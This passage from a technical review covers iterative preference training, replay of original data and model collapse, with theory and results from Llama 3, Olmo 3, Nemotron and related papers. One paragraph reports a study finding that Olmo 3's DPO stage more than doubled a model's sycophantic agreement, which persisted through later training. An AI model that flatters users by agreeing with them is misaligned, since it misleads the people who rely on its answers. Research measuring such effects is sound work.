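The 405-billion-parameter model also gained nothing from training on its own unverified code, and sometimes got worse. Meta solved this by running the code. The model wrote solutions and unit tests, and when a solution failed, it received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but became correct this way. Like fresh human data, the test results gave the model information it could not get from its own output alone.

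In the Llama 3 recipe, SFT on short texts alone greatly reduced the model's ability to handle long ones, which it had learned in pretraining. Making 0.1% of the examples long prevented this loss and gave the best balance between short-text and long-text performance. These examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, so they made up roughly 5% of all tokens in the SFT data. Meta generated them with earlier Llama 3 models, so they are a substitute for replay. DPO did not need long examples, possibly because it took fewer training steps.

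The six rounds combined fresh judgements, filtering, weight averaging and, apparently, restarts from the pretrained model. This shows that developers can use these methods together at large scale, but because they were combined, we cannot tell how much each one contributed.

### Preference rounds in recent open models

Few recent open recipes repeat the whole cycle six times. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two rounds of online RPO, a relative of DPO, with 500 training steps per round and a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score responses. The Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1. The smallest model in the family had one round for controlling when it reasons and another for following instructions.

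Other developers use a single preference stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies DPO once, between SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO after reinforcement learning, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses RLHF at that point. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model goes through only online DPO, but the 70-billion-parameter model first goes through DPO on fixed pairs. Both stages use the same set of prompts.

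The number of stages understates how often these models train on their own new responses. In online DPO, the model samples responses and a judge ranks them throughout the stage, so one stage resembles a long series of short rounds. Based on the on-policy data experiments in the previous section, this sampling should limit forgetting, but the judge stays the same unless the developers update it.

Nemotron 3 Super's developers also reduce the need for replay by training on all tasks together, instead of one after another, in their main reinforcement-learning stage. They say this helps prevent regressions on individual tasks.

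New preference data can come from models instead of people, and they can introduce a fault that later stages do not remove. Olmo 3's DPO stage for its instruction-following model used 125,000 pairs in which the preferred response came from the model expected to be better, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during this stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the first group.

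### Model collapse without selection

The strongest warnings about training on model outputs come from work on model collapse, in which each model is trained on text generated by the previous one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then used it to continue every 64-token passage in the training set with 64 new tokens. These continuations became the next model's training set, which was the same size as the original. The researchers repeated this process for about ten generations and ran each experiment five times.

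The paper reports perplexity, which uses the same formula as the branching factor but on real text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. In the runs that kept no original data, later models did worse, by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words. This probably means an increase of 20 to 28 points, since a rise from 20 to 28 would not match the starting value of 34. The later models also produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced.

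Other runs included a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training set, and perplexity rose only slightly. Those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so replay may not explain the whole difference.

Sampling alone can cause such a loss. Suppose 1% of texts mention a rare disease and each generation of a model learns from 100 samples. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 mentions the disease, and a model that copies its data perfectly would then never mention it again. If replay always draws ten of the 100 samples from the original data, the disease can still disappear, but it then has about a 10% chance of returning in each generation.

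Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the collapse because it selects highly probable continuations and so removes variety before training begins. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that less random sampling made models deteriorate faster.

They objected mainly that Shumailov and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, discarded old data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a 470-million-token collection of children's stories, starting each new model from scratch. The error on real stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the original data and all earlier generations' output. Replacing the data with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated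 ones slowed the deterioration but did not stop it.

They also proved a result for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data from the last one. Let the error of a model fitted to real data be 1. If new data replace old, the error after $n$ generations is $n$. If data accumulate, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64.$$

The noise from generation $i$ affects only a fraction $1/i$ of the accumulated data, and squaring the error turns this into $1/i^2$.

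| Generations | 1 | 3 | 6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old data | 1 | 3 | 6 | 100 |
| Replace, with growing synthetic datasets | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A bounded error can still be substantial, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also points out. Accumulating data eventually makes the error 64% higher than fitting the real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not end it, and the models stopped producing minor details such as glasses.

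*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes accumulating past data (replay) from adding new real data in each generation (fresh data). The 10% original data in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment is replay, because it comes from the same articles every time. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated this set-up for ten rounds and also found that 10% original data eased the collapse. Splitting the data among several models and training them on their pooled output helped more. A single model did best at first, but four models did best on average over all ten rounds. Meta's practice of comparing responses from different models might offer some of the same benefit, though Hodel and West did not study preference training.

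### What selection changes

Iterative DPO differs from these experiments because a judge compares the responses before the model learns from them. A competent judge can reject the strange errors that would otherwise pass from one generation to the next. But selection also pushes the model in the same direction every round. In the rare-disease example, the topic disappears by chance and a larger sample would prevent that, but if the judge slightly prefers other topics, the topic disappears regardless of sample size.

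Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round the model writes $K$ responses, a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model is trained to imitate the picks. With $K=2$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r}$ before rescaling, so $t$ rounds have the same ideal result as RLHF with $\beta=1/t$. Rewards therefore accumulate as they do in preference training with a moving reference, even though no model is trained on the rejected responses.

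They prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest possible reward. The guaranteed gain depends on how much the responses differ in reward, and selection removes those differences. In the long run the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. In theory, responses that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities, but as Lochab and colleagues showed, sampling a limited number of responses can break such ties.

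Mixing in original data stops the process before it is complete. In the earlier example, the judge prefers response A to response B 75% of the time, and the original model gives each a probability of 50%. With $K=2$, if a model gives A probability $p$, the pick is A with probability $1.5p-0.5p^2$. The table gives A's probability in percent for different shares of training data from the original model.

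| Original data | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 10% | 61.3 | 78.0 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| 50% | 56.3 | 60.7 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

With 10% original data, B can never fall below 5%, because it makes up half of the original data. A KL penalty guarantees no such minimum. In the model by Chen, He and colleagues, a reference that was 90% moving and 10% fixed left B at only 0.7%. The two models differ in other ways, but the main reason for the gap applies generally. Mixing in data adds probability to B directly, whereas a KL penalty only multiplies B's remaining probability.

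Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on drift for any set of responses. Picking one of $K$ samples can multiply a response's probability by at most $K$. If a share $u$ of the data is synthetic and $u$ is below $1/K$, repeated rounds can therefore never raise any response above $(1-u)/(1-uK)$ times its original probability, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_0)\le\log\frac{1-u}{1-uK}.$$

With $K=2$ and one third synthetic data, the model stays within 0.69 nats of the original. More intense selection makes the condition very strict. For the 10 to 30 samples per prompt that Meta used, the synthetic share would have to stay below 10% or even 3%. The process can settle without meeting the condition, as it does in the two mixed rows of the table.

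Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures and learned from 2,500 selected from them. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, nearly all the pictures became aeroplanes. When it favoured pictures that a classifier recognised with high confidence, whatever the category, some categories still grew at the expense of others. When the model trained on two parts original data to one part selected data, the categories stayed about equally common and the reward rose before levelling off.

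These results apply to training by imitation, so they support mixing original text into an SFT stage or adding a pretraining loss term, as InstructGPT did. Replaying old preference pairs in DPO, as DICE does, doesn't limit forgetting in the same way, because DPO can lower the probability of the preferred responses it trains on, an effect called likelihood displacement.

Original data also does not always make up for bad preference judgments. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model when some users chose pictures maliciously.

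Even sincere judgements may change under the model's influence. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a model in which users' preferences drift toward whatever the system produces. Without original data, a response with a large enough early lead displaces all others, and users come to prefer it. Enough original data makes the system and its users settle into the same state wherever they started. The proof probably requires far more original data than is needed in practice. At moderate sharpness of choice (the paper's $\tau=1$), its bound on how strongly selection amplifies differences is about 139, so the proof holds only if less than 0.7% of the data is synthetic. The result is still a reason to collect some judgements from people who have not spent months using the system.

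### Learning when old outputs return

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) uses "replay" in a different sense. In the paper's theory, it means that a model's own past outputs return among its training examples without a label. This kind of replay is at best harmless, and at worst it limits what the model can learn.

Language generation can be modeled as a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. It reveals one string at a time, and the generator responds to each with a string of its own. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its strings are valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also reveal anything the generator has already produced, including mistakes. If a string the generator produced later appears among the examples, the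 generator cannot use that example to determine whether the string is valid, because the adversary may be repeating a mistake.

The effect depends on how strong a guarantee one wants:

- If a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the collection, replay does no harm, and the same number still suffices. The generator restricts its outputs at the start so that returning guesses cannot mislead it.
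- If the number may depend on the language, some collections that are learnable without replay become unlearnable with it.
- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, after a stream that covers the whole language, replay is harmless for any collection that can be written as a list. It can make success impossible for larger collections.
- If the generator has to name a language that contains only valid strings, instead of producing strings one at a time, replay can defeat it even when the collection is finite.

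The theory assumes that an adversary chooses the examples and that the generator has unlimited computing power. It also requires only that the generator produce valid new strings. A generator could do this while ignoring most of the language, so the results don't rule out a loss of variety.

Racca and colleagues point out that their successful strategies resemble data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. Developers can apply the same idea to preference training by recording which model wrote each response and who judged it. Keeping such records is easy for data they generate themselves, but much harder for text from the web or for "human" responses that annotators may have written with a chatbot's help.
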